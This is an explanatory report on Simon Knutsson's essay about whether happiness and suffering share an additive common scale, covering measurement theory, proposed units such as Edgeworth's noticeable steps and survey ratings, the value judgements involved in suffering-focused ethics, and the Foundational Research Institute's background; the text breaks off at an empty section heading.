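# Simon Knutsson's "Measuring Happiness and Suffering" (Foundational Research Institute, 2016)

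## The question the essay asks and the scale an answer requires

*Measuring Happiness and Suffering*, a 2016 essay by the philosopher Simon Knutsson, is about whether happiness and suffering come in amounts that one can add up. People who think about the long-term future often say that it will contain more happiness than suffering, or less, and people who think about wild animals make similar claims about those in a forest or an ocean. Knutsson argues that such a claim can be correct only if happiness and suffering in different individuals lie on one numerical scale, roughly like the scales for length or weight. He doubts that such a scale exists, and he concludes that talk of a net positive future partly expresses the speaker's values.

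Knutsson uses "happiness" to mean roughly feeling good and "suffering" to mean roughly feeling bad, so "pleasure" and "displeasure" would do nearly as well. He starts from the common assumption that these words name facts about a mind, whereas "well-being" is an evaluative term for how good or bad a life is for whoever leads it. The problem doesn't depend much on the choice of happiness and suffering, since someone who thinks that lives go well through friendship, achievement or satisfied preferences also has to add those things up.

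The question "Is the balance among wild animals positive or negative?" can mean at least three things, which Knutsson separates at the outset. The first is whether quantities of happiness and suffering exist in the world, with one total larger than the other. The second is whether anybody can find out what those quantities are, if they exist. The third is whether somebody could measure happiness and suffering by assigning them numbers whose sum has a meaning.

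Whether a quantity exists and whether it can be measured are separate questions. A definite number of fish swam in the Atlantic at noon on 1 January 1500, though nobody will ever know it. Knutsson does not believe that there was also a definite number for the balance of happiness and suffering among those fish. If two people give different figures for the number of fish, at least one of them is wrong, and better records would help. But if no quantity exists for the balance, they could agree on every fact about the fish and still disagree about the balance. Even then, the question about measurement is not fully settled, because a person can propose a way of assigning numbers without claiming that it tracks anything already there.

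Knutsson first wrote the essay for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) on 16 May 2016 and last updated it on 1 August 2018. This report describes the 2018 revision, which is the version on his website. At least the classification of approaches to measurement took its present form after 2016, since it draws on the autumn 2017 edition of an encyclopedia entry.

### The author and the institute

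Knutsson came to the subject through charity evaluation. Knutsson (2019) recounts that he began volunteering in 2008 for GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with a donation, and became one of its four staff members in 2010. A few years later he chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal charities. He then worked as a researcher at FRI, which he broke with in 2019, and became a doctoral student in philosophy. His Stockholm University profile lists value theory, population ethics and risks of astronomical future suffering among his main interests.

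Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates FRI's founding to July 2013. That month Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering who worked at Microsoft at the time, ran a Facebook poll to name a new institute for research on future suffering. On 6 March 2020 FRI announced its new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, having moved to London and come to find the old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small research group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

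The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions*, a list in which the institute scored research topics out of ten, shows fairly clearly what the institute worked on around the time of the essay. The list is undated and now opens with a notice that it is out of date, but one of its subpages, *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views*, is dated August 2016, three months after Knutsson's essay. The top score, 10/10, went to the question of how much suffering different kinds of artificial intelligence would cause, whether or not they were under human control. Suffering-focused ethics scored 8/10, scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI scored 6/10, and anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist at this time and place, scored 4/10.

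Several entries on this list depend on the problem Knutsson addresses. One, scored at 8/10, concerns what, if anything, follows from the fact that a person would accept a day of torture in exchange for ten extra happy years. Another, which has no score, concerns the net effect of climate change, insecticides and meat production on the suffering of wild animals.

"Suffering-focused ethics" was the institute's own label. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) applies it to moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering, and adds that most of these views are pluralistic, meaning they also value other things. Knutsson and Vinding's *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024) defines the term similarly and notes that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

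The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of an outcome with "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than has ever existed on Earth. The older concept of existential risk instead covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In an example from the Center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the future already holds 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event would add 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The risk of that event is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk.

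The same article explains most clearly why anyone at FRI should have cared about the balance. According to the article, efforts to prevent extinction have positive value only if the expected future ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness one takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Some well-known members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, had privately put the ratio at a million to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk thought this far too high. It also granted, in a footnote, that such ratios rest on subjective judgement calls and seem meaningless until one specifies an exchange rate. Knutsson's essay in effect examines both points.

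### Which scales permit a sum

Knutsson works with a population of four. Ann suffers, while Ben, Chloe and Diana are happy, and Ann's suffering is twice the magnitude of the happiness of each of the others. Write −2 for Ann and +1 for everyone else, and the balance is

−2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1,

which is positive. The arithmetic is trivial. What needs explaining is when the plus sign tells us something about the four people, and when it is only a product of the numbers that somebody happened to write down. A good way to find out is to ask which other numbers would have recorded the same facts equally well. If the sign survives every such change of numbers, it belongs to the facts.

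An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, ranks things as more or less but doesn't measure by how much. Any numbers that keep the order are equally good, so Ann could be assigned −5 instead of −2, because she would still be below zero and below her three companions. But the balance would then change from −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 to −5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −2, turning negative though nothing about Ann has changed. Sums on an ordinal scale are therefore meaningless.

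It would help to know the sizes of the gaps. An interval scale, such as Celsius, provides this information. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If the zero for feelings were also a convention, we could subtract 1 from every number without changing the gaps between the four people, but the sum would change from 1 to −3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −3. Calculating a balance therefore requires a true zero, a point at which an individual feels neither good nor bad. Knutsson notes that anyone who wants a balance would have to explain why there is such a point and where it lies.

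A ratio scale has a true zero. We can choose only the size of the unit, as with metres and feet, and "twice as much" means the same in either. Changing the unit multiplies every number by the same positive factor *k*, so the sum becomes *k* × (−2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = *k*, which is still positive. Knutsson gives the example of doubling every number, which gives −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2. The total has changed, but Ann's suffering is still twice the happiness of each of the others, and happiness still outweighs suffering.

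The full name of the scale Knutsson requires, an *interpersonally additive ratio scale*, contains two further conditions. One is that amounts can be added together. Density has a true zero, and lead is more than eleven times as dense as water, yet two lead blocks side by side are no denser than one. Their weight, by contrast, is the sum of the two blocks' weights. Claims about the total happiness of a population depend on happiness being additive in the way weight is. Happiness can be added like this only if the relation "happier than" meets certain formal requirements, including transitivity (if Ann is happier than Ben and Ben is happier than Chloe, Ann is happier than Chloe).

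The other condition is that the unit be the same for everybody. Suppose each person had their own ratio scale, on which today's suffering could be twice yesterday's, but nothing linked one person's unit to another's. We could then double Ann's numbers without changing anyone else's, and the total would be −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1. This difficulty doesn't arise for a balance within a single life, at least if the unit holds steady over the years, but the next one does.

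### Why two separate scales are not enough

Length and weight are never less than zero. A scale for happiness and suffering, as Knutsson observes in a note, has to extend both above and below zero, which raises the question of whether a step above zero is the same size as a step below it. Someone could accept that one pain can be twice as great as another, and one joy twice as great as another, but deny that a joy can be twice as great as a pain. Happiness and suffering would then each have a ratio scale, with no common unit between them.

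On that view the unit of happiness may be changed without touching the unit of suffering. Let the new unit of happiness be twice as large as the old, so that the number for each happy person falls from 1 to 0.5. Ann stays where she was. The sum is now

−2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5,

and the balance has gone from positive to negative. Every ratio that the two scales record is intact: Ben is exactly as happy as Chloe, and if Ann had suffered twice as much she would now stand at −4. The two sets of numbers describe the same four people equally well and disagree about whether happiness or suffering prevails among them.

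This result does not depend on the particular figures. Let *H* be the total happiness in a population, measured on the happiness scale, and *S* the total suffering, written as a positive number on the suffering scale. A change of units multiplies *H* by some positive number *a* and *S* by some positive number *b*. The balance is then *aH* − *bS*, which is positive exactly when *a*/*b* is greater than *S*/*H*. For Ann and her companions, *S*/*H* is 2/3, so halving the happiness numbers, which makes *a*/*b* equal to 1/2, makes the balance negative. On a single scale, *a*/*b* is always 1, so a change of units cannot change the sign. With two scales, the facts do not determine *a*/*b*, so the balance for any population with both happiness and suffering can be positive or negative, depending on the units.

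The difficulty remains when the numbers are large, although it can seem less likely to matter. In the future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, if each has one unit on the relevant scale, the balance is positive unless one unit of suffering offsets more than ten billion units of happiness. Calling that a safe margin, as most people would, requires a view about how much happiness makes up for how much suffering, and the two scales do not contain that information.

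One could choose a conversion rate between the scales and calculate a result, but whether the result was positive or negative would depend on the rate chosen. The result would be a fact about the population only if the rate were itself a fact, and the dispute over measurement is largely about whether anything could make it one.

### What the requirement leaves out

Knutsson asks for a common scale but not for exact figures, and accepts statements like "Ann suffers roughly ten times as much as Ben is happy". In the example with four people, Ann's true figure could lie anywhere between 0 and −3 and the balance would still be positive. Figures on two unconnected scales can't give a usable answer however precise they are, but rough figures on a common scale can, unless the two totals are close.

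Knutsson also limits the requirement to populations in which some individuals are happy and some suffer. If everyone suffers, every number is negative, so the sum is negative whatever units one picks, even a different unit for each person. Comparing two such populations requires a common scale for suffering, to determine whether a few terrible lives contain more suffering than many mildly bad ones, but it doesn't require a unit of happiness. The same is true of the definition of an s-risk, which compares future suffering with past suffering and leaves happiness out.

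Knutsson assumes that far-future scenarios and animal populations contain both happy and suffering individuals. A claim about the net balance in these cases requires a scale with a true zero and the same unit for happiness and suffering. The scale must also be the same for humans, fish and whatever minds may exist thousands of years from now.

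## Proposed units of happiness and suffering, and the objections to them

### Why economists gave up on the scale

Most economists deny that a scale of this kind exists. Knutsson quotes two textbooks through the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who collected such passages to dispute them. In one, Roger Miller writes that "no one really believes that we can actually measure utils", a util being a unit of utility. In the other, probably the most widely used economics textbook, Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus write that economists "generally reject the notion of a cardinal, measurable, utility". Utility is cardinal if the sizes of the differences between levels are meaningful, as well as the order of the levels. According to Ng, the same doubt is very common among sociologists and psychologists who study happiness.

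In a 1982 survey that Knutsson draws on heavily, the philosopher Lars Bergström observed that the nineteenth-century utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick did not seem worried about comparing one person's utility with another's. A century later, the dominant view, at least among economists, was that such comparisons are impossible, or else subjective and unscientific.

This consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists mostly use "utility" as an index of what people choose. Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), points out that demand theory needs only the order of a consumer's preferences, since any utility numbers that keep the order predict the same purchases. He accepts this but objects when economists reject the size of utility altogether, which he compares to making him shave off his moustache because he doesn't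 need it for eating.

Knutsson has two informal reasons for doubt that do not depend on what economists need. One is that happiness and suffering may be too different to share a scale. Close relationships may be good for a person and being deceived may be bad, but it hardly makes sense to say that someone has close relationships five times as much as she is deceived. Happiness and suffering could be like that. This example is an easier case, though, because close relationships and deception have little in common, whereas pleasure and pain are both feelings, and it is at least natural to place them on either side of a neutral point.

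The other reason applies if well-being consists in getting what one wants. We can tell how much more strongly Ann wants one thing than another from what she chooses, or would choose. But no "choosing super subject" chooses for Ann and Ben together, so no choice would show whose desire is stronger. Knutsson takes this argument roughly from the philosopher Bengt Brülde. The argument also casts doubt on balances within a single life, because Ann at twenty and Ann at sixty choose separately.

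### Finding a quantity, stipulating one, or testing for one

One way to measure happiness and suffering is to look for a quantity that exists before anyone measures it, as a planet's mass does. On this approach, the claim that one experience is twice as painful as another is correct only if pain has a structure that matches it. Knutsson does not believe that pain, pleasure or well-being has such a structure, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it can't.

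One can also stipulate a unit as a suggestion about how we ought to think, without claiming that it describes something that already exists. Such a unit can't be inaccurate, only more or less appealing as a basis for moral decisions. Knutsson knows of no ratio scale for happiness or suffering that he finds appealing in this way.

Psychologists often take a different approach, which the philosopher Erik Angner calls psychometric. They postulate something unobservable, such as anxiety or intelligence, propose a measure of it, and check whether the measure rises and falls as expected with behaviour, circumstances and other people's judgements. Knutsson grants that this might even produce a ratio scale, but he doubts that it helps much if a measure behaves as expected, because the correct measure, if there is one, might behave in ways we don't expect, and a different measure might be ethically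 more attractive. His objection seems a little too quick, since people came to trust thermometers partly because different thermometers agreed with one another and with what felt hot. Still, such agreement is better evidence that a measure has the order right than that it has a true zero or a common unit for joy and pain.

### Counting the smallest noticeable steps

The most explicit proposal for a unit comes from the economist Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). His unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can perceive. Edgeworth held that all such increments are equal, for all pleasures and all persons, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof" (quoted by Ng). The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea in defence of classical hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of pleasure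 minus displeasure. To find the balance for Ann and Ben, one would subtract the number of steps Ann is below neutral from the number Ben is above it. If Edgeworth's principle holds, this puts everyone's happiness and suffering on one scale. Bergström thought this method the most acceptable from a strictly utilitarian point of view.

Tännsjö's main change is to count differences too small to notice directly. Suppose a person can't tell state A from state B, or B from C, but does notice that C is worse than A. If only noticed steps counted, the distances from A to B and from B to C would both be 0, yet the distance from A to C would be 1. Tännsjö concludes that B is slightly worse than A and slightly better than C, and that the person notices this only indirectly, by comparing each with a third state. He considers these smaller differences morally relevant. But if feelings vary continuously,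 a suitable third state could separate any two feelings, however close, and no smallest difference would remain to serve as the unit.

Like Knutsson, we can set the refinement aside and speak of perceivable steps. Adam and Bob touch the same hot pan. Adam can tell apart 20 steps of displeasure between comfort and the burn, and Bob only 10, so their scores are −20 and −10, and Adam counts as suffering twice as much. Chloe is happy, at 15 steps above neutral. The total for Adam and Chloe is −20 + 15 = −5, but for Bob and Chloe it is −10 + 15 = 5, so whether happiness outweighs suffering depends on which man we pair with Chloe.

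Knutsson finds this implausible. Adam may just draw finer distinctions, as a trained musician can tell apart more pitches between two notes without hearing a wider interval. Whether Adam suffers more, let alone twice as much, would depend on something else.

Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians are willing to let people with finer discrimination count for more. He adds that once indirectly noticed differences also count, the view disadvantages people with poor sensibility rather than people who are bad at telling feelings apart. He thinks this is unobjectionable if pleasure and displeasure are what matter. This is a good answer if Adam's burn does feel worse than Bob's. But Adam's number would also be 20 if his burn felt just like Bob's and he divided it more finely. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how bad each burn feels without counting steps, and counting steps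 was the proposed way to find out.

According to Baccini's *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth multiplied each being's pleasure by a "capacity for pleasure", which he believed rose with evolution. He therefore denied that Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla of the day, should "count for one", and he applied the same reasoning to human races, classes and sexes. Tännsjö's view doesn't require any of these beliefs, but it does make how much a mind counts depend heavily on how many steps it contains. A mind with a million steps between comfort and the burn would count for as much as 100,000 minds like Bob's. Knutsson is especially reluctant to accept this for minds that somebody might design to notice tiny increments.

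Knutsson also objects that fish can't communicate their just noticeable differences, so we would have to guess how badly they feel in terms of steps. To him, this sounds more like a way of conceiving of fish welfare than a way of measuring it. He also doubts that the unit is value-free, since a person who reports a step in unpleasantness may be judging how bad the new state is.

### Reading the answer off the brain

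Measuring brain activity does not by itself provide a unit of happiness or suffering. Edgeworth imagined a measuring device he called a "hedonimeter", and Bergström calls proposals of this type "science fiction methods". Suppose such a device records a level of 40 in the part of Ann's brain that is active when she suffers, and 20 in the part of Ben's that is active when he is happy. Ann suffers twice as much as Ben is happy only if one unit of her activity amounts to as much suffering as one unit of his amounts to happiness. The recordings don't show whether this is so, because whoever calibrates the device must already know which processes in different individuals correspond to equal amounts. The device could still help a person who has a conception of the unit to apply it consistently.

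The same difficulty arises for a recent theory of pleasantness. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) identifies pleasantness and unpleasantness with the rate at which signals from inside the body change a mathematical quantity. The theory offers an explanation of why losses affect us more than equal gains, and pain that persists while these signals stay constant would count against it. But such evidence concerns when and why a creature feels pain. We would need a further assumption to conclude that the same rate of change in a human and in a fish is the same quantity of suffering.

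### A burning man, a fish and a digital mind

Even if we accept noticeable steps as the unit, in some cases we can't count them. Experimenters could ask volunteers about mild pains, but nobody could run an experiment to answer Knutsson's question of how many steps of displeasure a man perceives when he is covered in petrol and burning. An antelope being eaten alive, or a fish dying from a change of pressure, couldn't report the number, yet such deaths may matter a great deal to the balance of happiness and suffering in nature. The far future may also contain minds very unlike ours, perhaps digital ones, whose steps we have no idea how to count.

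A language model can at least answer questions, but this doesn't help much in measuring any happiness or suffering it has. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), researchers told a model to collect as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and warned that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary pain, which the researchers rated on a scale from 0 to 10. They also ran a version with pleasure. A model's choices can show how it trades points against ratings, but not how much feeling, if any, a rating stands for, because the researchers supplied the scale.

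Knutsson thinks attitudes would be easier to measure than sensations. The philosopher Fred Feldman holds that happiness consists in being pleased about things, and that a person's happiness at a moment is the sum of the strengths of these attitudes, with displeasure counted as negative. In his example, Tom is pleased about living in Massachusetts, about sitting out on his deck and about the scent of the roses, but displeased about a speeding ticket. If the strengths of these attitudes are 4, 3, 2 and −5, Tom's happiness is 4 + 3 + 2 − 5 = 4.

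Feldman therefore has one scale for being pleased and being displeased. He believes that amounts on it can be added, at least over time within a life, though he "would not want to take the numbers very seriously". Tom's total does not by itself provide a unit that also applies to anyone else. To apply the scale to a herd of antelopes, someone would have to list and rate everything that each antelope is pleased or displeased about, which Knutsson considers completely impracticable. Caspar Oesterheld's formal method for extracting an agent's preferences from a physical description of the world requires complete knowledge of the agent's physical configuration, and probably no computer, however powerful, could carry it out.

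### The case for measurement

Ng thinks that everyday experience refutes the sceptics. He compares your present situation (A), the same situation plus an ant bite (B), and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid (C). If preferences were purely ordinal, you could say that you prefer A to B and B to C, but not that the second preference is stronger, which Ng finds incredible. He also has no difficulty locating his own zero. He isn't troubled that exact figures are hard to give, because water has a volume even though we may be unable to judge which of two differently shaped containers holds more of it.

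The acid example counts against a purely ordinal view, but it doesn't establish the scale needed to weigh happiness against suffering. Both changes are harms, so the example leaves open whether a joy can be as large as a pain. It also involves only one person.

For comparisons between people, Ng relies on Edgeworth's unit, which he has used in a survey of happiness. He derives from axioms that the steps are equal, instead of assuming it. His main axiom is roughly that if nobody prefers *y* to *x*, and at least half the population prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is better for society. A gain that half the population can just notice then outweighs a loss that the other half can't notice, which makes the just noticeable difference a common unit. If the derivation works, everyone's happiness and suffering can be measured on one scale. But anyone who denies that Adam's burn counts for twice as much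 as Bob's has a reason to reject the axiom, which is itself a claim about what is better for society.

Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, use duration to build a scale of happiness and suffering. Suppose Ann is indifferent between having both an hour of toothache and three hours of pleasant music, and having neither. An episode that lasts no time has a value of zero, and the values of hours of constant intensity add up as lengths do. If an hour of music is worth 1, the toothache is worth −3, because −3 + 3 × 1 = 0. A worse toothache that takes six hours of music to make up for is worth −6, so it is twice as bad. This puts Ann's happiness and suffering on a single ratio scale with a true zero.

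The method works only if Ann is willing to make such trades. Skyrms and Narens acknowledge that some of the assumptions are psychologically questionable, including that enough of a small good can make up for any bad. If no amount of music would compensate Ann for an hour of torture, the method can't assign that hour a finite number.

It doesn't give Ann and Ben a common unit either. An hour of music is worth 1 to Ann only because somebody chose that unit, and the same is true of Ben, so Skyrms and Narens regard sums across people as meaningless. They recommend multiplying instead. Say that outcome A is worth 5 to Peter and 2 to Paul, while outcome B is worth 4 to Peter and 3 to Paul. The products are 10 and 12, so B is better. If we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, the products become 1,000 and 1,200, and B is still better, but the sums change from 7 for each outcome to 502 for A and 403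 for B. Multiplication works when everyone has net pleasure and, with an adjustment of sign, when everyone has net pain. Skyrms and Narens see no sensible way to combine the two when some people are happy and others suffer, which is the kind of population for which people want to know the balance.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, find common units that have no zero point. In their simplest case, the unit is based on a commodity. If one more unit of the commodity always raises everybody's utility by 1, then a gain of 5 means the same for Ann as for Ben. They extend this to any systematic change in the state of society that has the same property. The unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so one could compare Ann's loss with Ben's gain but not say whether either of them is above zero. Several units may qualify, and they will generally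 rank outcomes differently, so choosing among them requires further economic or normative considerations. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their numbers measure what anyone feels.

Surveys may seem to avoid these problems, since people readily rate their happiness from 0 to 10. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) says the answers can be treated as cardinal only if the points are equally spaced and a 7 means the same for everyone. He argues that respondents who want to be understood, and can't consult one another, will choose the interpretation they expect others to choose. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place may both go to Grand Central Station for the same reason. Plant thinks the obvious interpretation is an evenly spaced scale whose ends are the realistic limits of happiness.

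Plant also reviews the evidence. When Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", their marks rose almost linearly with their measured height. In another study, people in several European countries rated the same descriptions of fictional lives. Correcting for national differences in those ratings changed each country's average life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Plant concludes that departures from the two conditions are probably too small to overturn many findings.

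Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, is less confident. The range from indifference to agony is vast, and people may compress it, as untrained listeners do when they rate loudness. On Wodak's illustrative curve, one report of 10 and one of 90 represent a total of 88.75 units of actual well-being, while two reports of 50 represent 130. Plant answers that a respondent who used a private curve could not expect anyone to understand her. That is fairly persuasive for everyday moods. But we can't learn much from heights or fictional lives about how people rate extreme pain, and compression would do the most damage there, because sums of the ratings would understate the worst suffering.

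Plant assumes that feelings are quantities, meaning that people can be more or less happy. An ordinal scale already allows for that, so this doesn't resolve Knutsson's doubt. Even if both of Plant's conditions hold, calculating a balance also requires a neutral point. Suppose four people answer 3, 6, 6 and 6. If 5 is neutral, the balance is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, but if 5.5 is neutral, it is −2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1. A survey could ask people to use 5 for neutral, but this would help only with respondents who can follow the instruction, which excludes wild animals.

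## Value judgements in the comparison, and what "more weight to suffering" means

If happiness and suffering have no common scale, someone who says that a future will contain more happiness than suffering is, in Knutsson's view, partly judging how good the happiness is and how bad the suffering is. The speaker is in effect calling this future good overall, and can't be reporting two totals. Two people who disagree about the balance may agree about everyone's mental states and differ over, for example, which lives are worth living. Knutsson doesn't accuse either of them of bias, because a biased estimate misses a correct answer and he thinks there is no correct answer in cases like these.

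Knutsson mostly has in mind far-future scenarios and large animal populations. He accepts that we may choose a definition of suffering because it picks out something that matters morally, but he treats whether Ann suffers under that definition as a factual question about her mind. In his view, saying that her suffering is greater than Ben's happiness involves a value judgement.

The idea goes back at least to James Griffin's *Is Unhappiness Morally More Important Than Happiness?* (1979). Suppose Ann is indifferent between a day with both a headache and a concert and a day with neither. Griffin suggests that in many situations Ann makes only one judgement, rather than first noticing that the pleasure equals the pain and being indifferent for that reason. Judging the amounts equal is "not independent of, not distinguishable from" being indifferent to having both.

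In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit says that a pleasure can be greater than a pain in a "normative" sense. The pleasure is greater if the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to have both rather than neither. For example, it might be worth enduring intense cold on a mountain's summit for a sublime view. Knutsson cites this passage but isn't sure exactly what Parfit means.

Parfit only partly supports Knutsson. He thinks such comparisons are very imprecise but often true, whereas Knutsson calls them subjective. A normative comparison is subjective only if questions about value have no correct answers, and the argument about scales doesn't show that. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* goes further than Parfit. On Rawlette's view, goodness and badness are themselves qualities that we feel, so a comparison could be both evaluative and factual.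 Someone could therefore agree with Knutsson that the comparison is evaluative and still think there is a right answer about the future.

### Comparing intensity without judging value

Knutsson says he essentially sides with an objector whom the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduces in a 2010 paper on asymmetries in value. The objector holds that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good, and that the comparison doesn't describe any independent psychological fact.

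Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), takes the opposite view. He believes that happiness and suffering lie on one factual scale and that "suffering is more bad than happiness is good". Tännsjö, who measures in noticeable steps, agrees about the scale but gives each step of pleasure or displeasure the same weight. They disagree only about value, since both think there are factual amounts of happiness and suffering to compare.

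Mayerfeld's best-known example concerns anaesthesia. Suppose a new drug, with no drawbacks, gave people a joy as intense as the agony that anaesthesia spares surgical patients. It seems clear to Mayerfeld that providing the drug would be less important than providing the anaesthesia. Many people will agree, but the example works only if "as intense" has a meaning that doesn't depend on value. If we could match the joy to the agony only by judging whether it was as good as the agony was bad, a joy that was less important to provide than the agony was to prevent would not count as equally intense.

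Eric Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), a doctoral thesis that Hurka supervised, defends the factual comparison. Mathison points out that we can sensibly ask whether the value of a pleasure rises at the same rate as its intensity, whereas we can't ask this about beauty and its value, because beauty is already a matter of value. Following Hurka, he adds that we can easily see that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, and that pleasures and pains of similar intensity seem to take up similar amounts of our attention. He thinks one could in principle list pleasures and pains that match in intensity, perhaps pairing a morning coffee with a dose of cough syrup, and an orgasm with a broken leg.

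The jelly bean example doesn't settle much. Torture is also far worse than a jelly bean is good, so Hurka's objector would expect us to find the comparison just as easy. Attention is a more promising measure, because an observer might estimate how absorbed someone is without judging whether the experience is good or bad. But Mathison himself believes that the worst pains are more intense than any possible pleasure, and if ecstasy and torture can each fill a person's whole attention, measuring attention won't show that difference. The measure would then fail at the extremes, where it matters most for suffering-focused ethics.

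Christopher Woodard tries to make such a comparison in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*. Some psychologists think that people can match the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, so perhaps one person could also match a pleasure to a pain. Woodard imagines a warm bath whose pleasure is as intense as the pain of being cold to a certain degree, and asks whether adding thirty minutes of each would make his life better or worse. If it would make his life worse, that would be some evidence that pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. He can't answer confidently, and to the extent that he leans towards an answer, he suspects that his judgement of quantity "may reflect, rather than precede" his judgement of value.

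Woodard allows that other people may be better at this. His difficulty is good evidence for Knutsson's account of what people do when they make such comparisons, at least if Woodard is typical. It is weaker evidence that no quantity exists, since a person could be unable to separate two things that are distinct.

### Why utilitarians want a factual scale

Utilitarians have a particular reason to resist Knutsson's thesis. Tännsjö wants to say what makes the world better or worse "in purely empirical terms" if possible, and he reports that classical hedonistic utilitarians have often prided themselves on having a purely empirical test of right action. The Norwegian philosopher Harald Ofstad objected that while a thermometer compares the heat of two liquids objectively, "weighing" the intensity of experiences is really a judgement of value. Bergström asked in reply why there couldn't be a rule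 for the weighing, and proposed using Edgeworth's smallest noticeable step.

Without such a rule, utilitarianism is hard to distinguish from rivals such as prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a doctor can raise Ann from −10 to −9 or Ben from 4 to 5. A utilitarian regards the two benefits as equally important, while a prioritarian would help Ann. But if the doctor put Ann at −10 rather than −5 partly because her condition seemed so urgent, the number already includes some priority for the badly off. Tännsjö makes this point himself and concludes that well-being had better be an empirical notion if the two theories are to remain distinct. The same problem arises in distinguishing utilitarianism from the negative views that are supposed to give suffering extra weight.

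### Six people and two judges

Knutsson worked out what this means for suffering-focused ethics in a companion essay, *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?* (2016). Weak negative views count both happiness and suffering but are usually said to give suffering more weight. Non-negative views, such as traditional utilitarianism, supposedly give the two equal weight.

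Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a graph. The horizontal axis shows someone's suffering to the left of zero and their happiness to the right. The vertical axis shows how much this adds to or subtracts from the value of the world. On a non-negative view, the line is straight and passes through zero, so 5 units of happiness add as much value as 5 units of suffering take away. On a simple weak negative view, the line is steeper on the left, and 5 units of suffering might take away 10 units of value. In other versions, the line curves, so that each further unit of suffering is worse than the last, or the value of happiness levels off below an upper limit.

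The graph works only if happiness and suffering share one ratio scale, and only if an observer could in principle place people on that scale without making value judgements. If the graph is applied to several people, the scale must also be the same for all of them. If happiness and suffering had separate scales, we could draw only two half-graphs, and comparing their steepness would be meaningless.

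Knutsson then drops the assumption that the placements are value-free. Ann, Ben and Chloe are suffering, Ann most severely and Chloe least. Dan, Erica and Fred are happy, Dan least and Fred most. Two judges, one with a non-negative view and one with a weak negative view, know the same concrete facts about all six and agree on this ranking, but they place the six at different points on the axis. Knutsson calls the non-negative judge more optimistic and the other more pessimistic. Suppose they choose these numbers:

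| Person | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −3 | −6 |
| Ben | −2 | −4 |
| Chloe | −1 | −2 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 |
| Erica | 3 | 3 |
| Fred | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | −3 |

Both judges now give every unit the same weight, so their lines are straight with the same slope and neither view is asymmetric. They still disagree about whether the group is well off on balance. If we had kept the optimist's numbers and doubled the weight of suffering, the total would have been 2 × (−6) + 9 = −3, which is the pessimist's result. The same verdict can therefore be described as giving suffering a weight of two on the optimist's numbers or a weight of one on the pessimist's.

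In a more concrete example, someone with a non-negative view says that a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked towards all her life is as happy as a depressed person on the verge of suicide is miserable. Someone with a weak negative view replies that the happiness is nowhere near as great, and that matching the misery would perhaps take a heroin rush or a happiness no human has ever felt. Knutsson regards this as at least partly a disagreement about values, though neither person gives extra weight to a unit of happiness or suffering.

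The case depends on the placements being value judgements. If there were a fact about how much Ann suffers, at least one of the judges would be wrong, and their dispute would be partly empirical. The usual description, that one side gives suffering more weight, fits only people who agree on how much everyone feels but disagree about how much it counts. Mayerfeld and Tännsjö at least believe they are in that position, so Knutsson is happy to call their views asymmetric and symmetric, respectively.

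Most people who argue about the future are not in that position. Some don't believe in the scale, some don't know what a unit would be, and others believe in units but can't count them in the case being discussed. For these people, Knutsson treats "weak negative" as a label for a tendency to judge suffering as more severe, relative to happiness, than other people do. The label is comparative, like "tall", so whether it fits someone depends on whom they are compared with.

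### Ord's charge of incoherence

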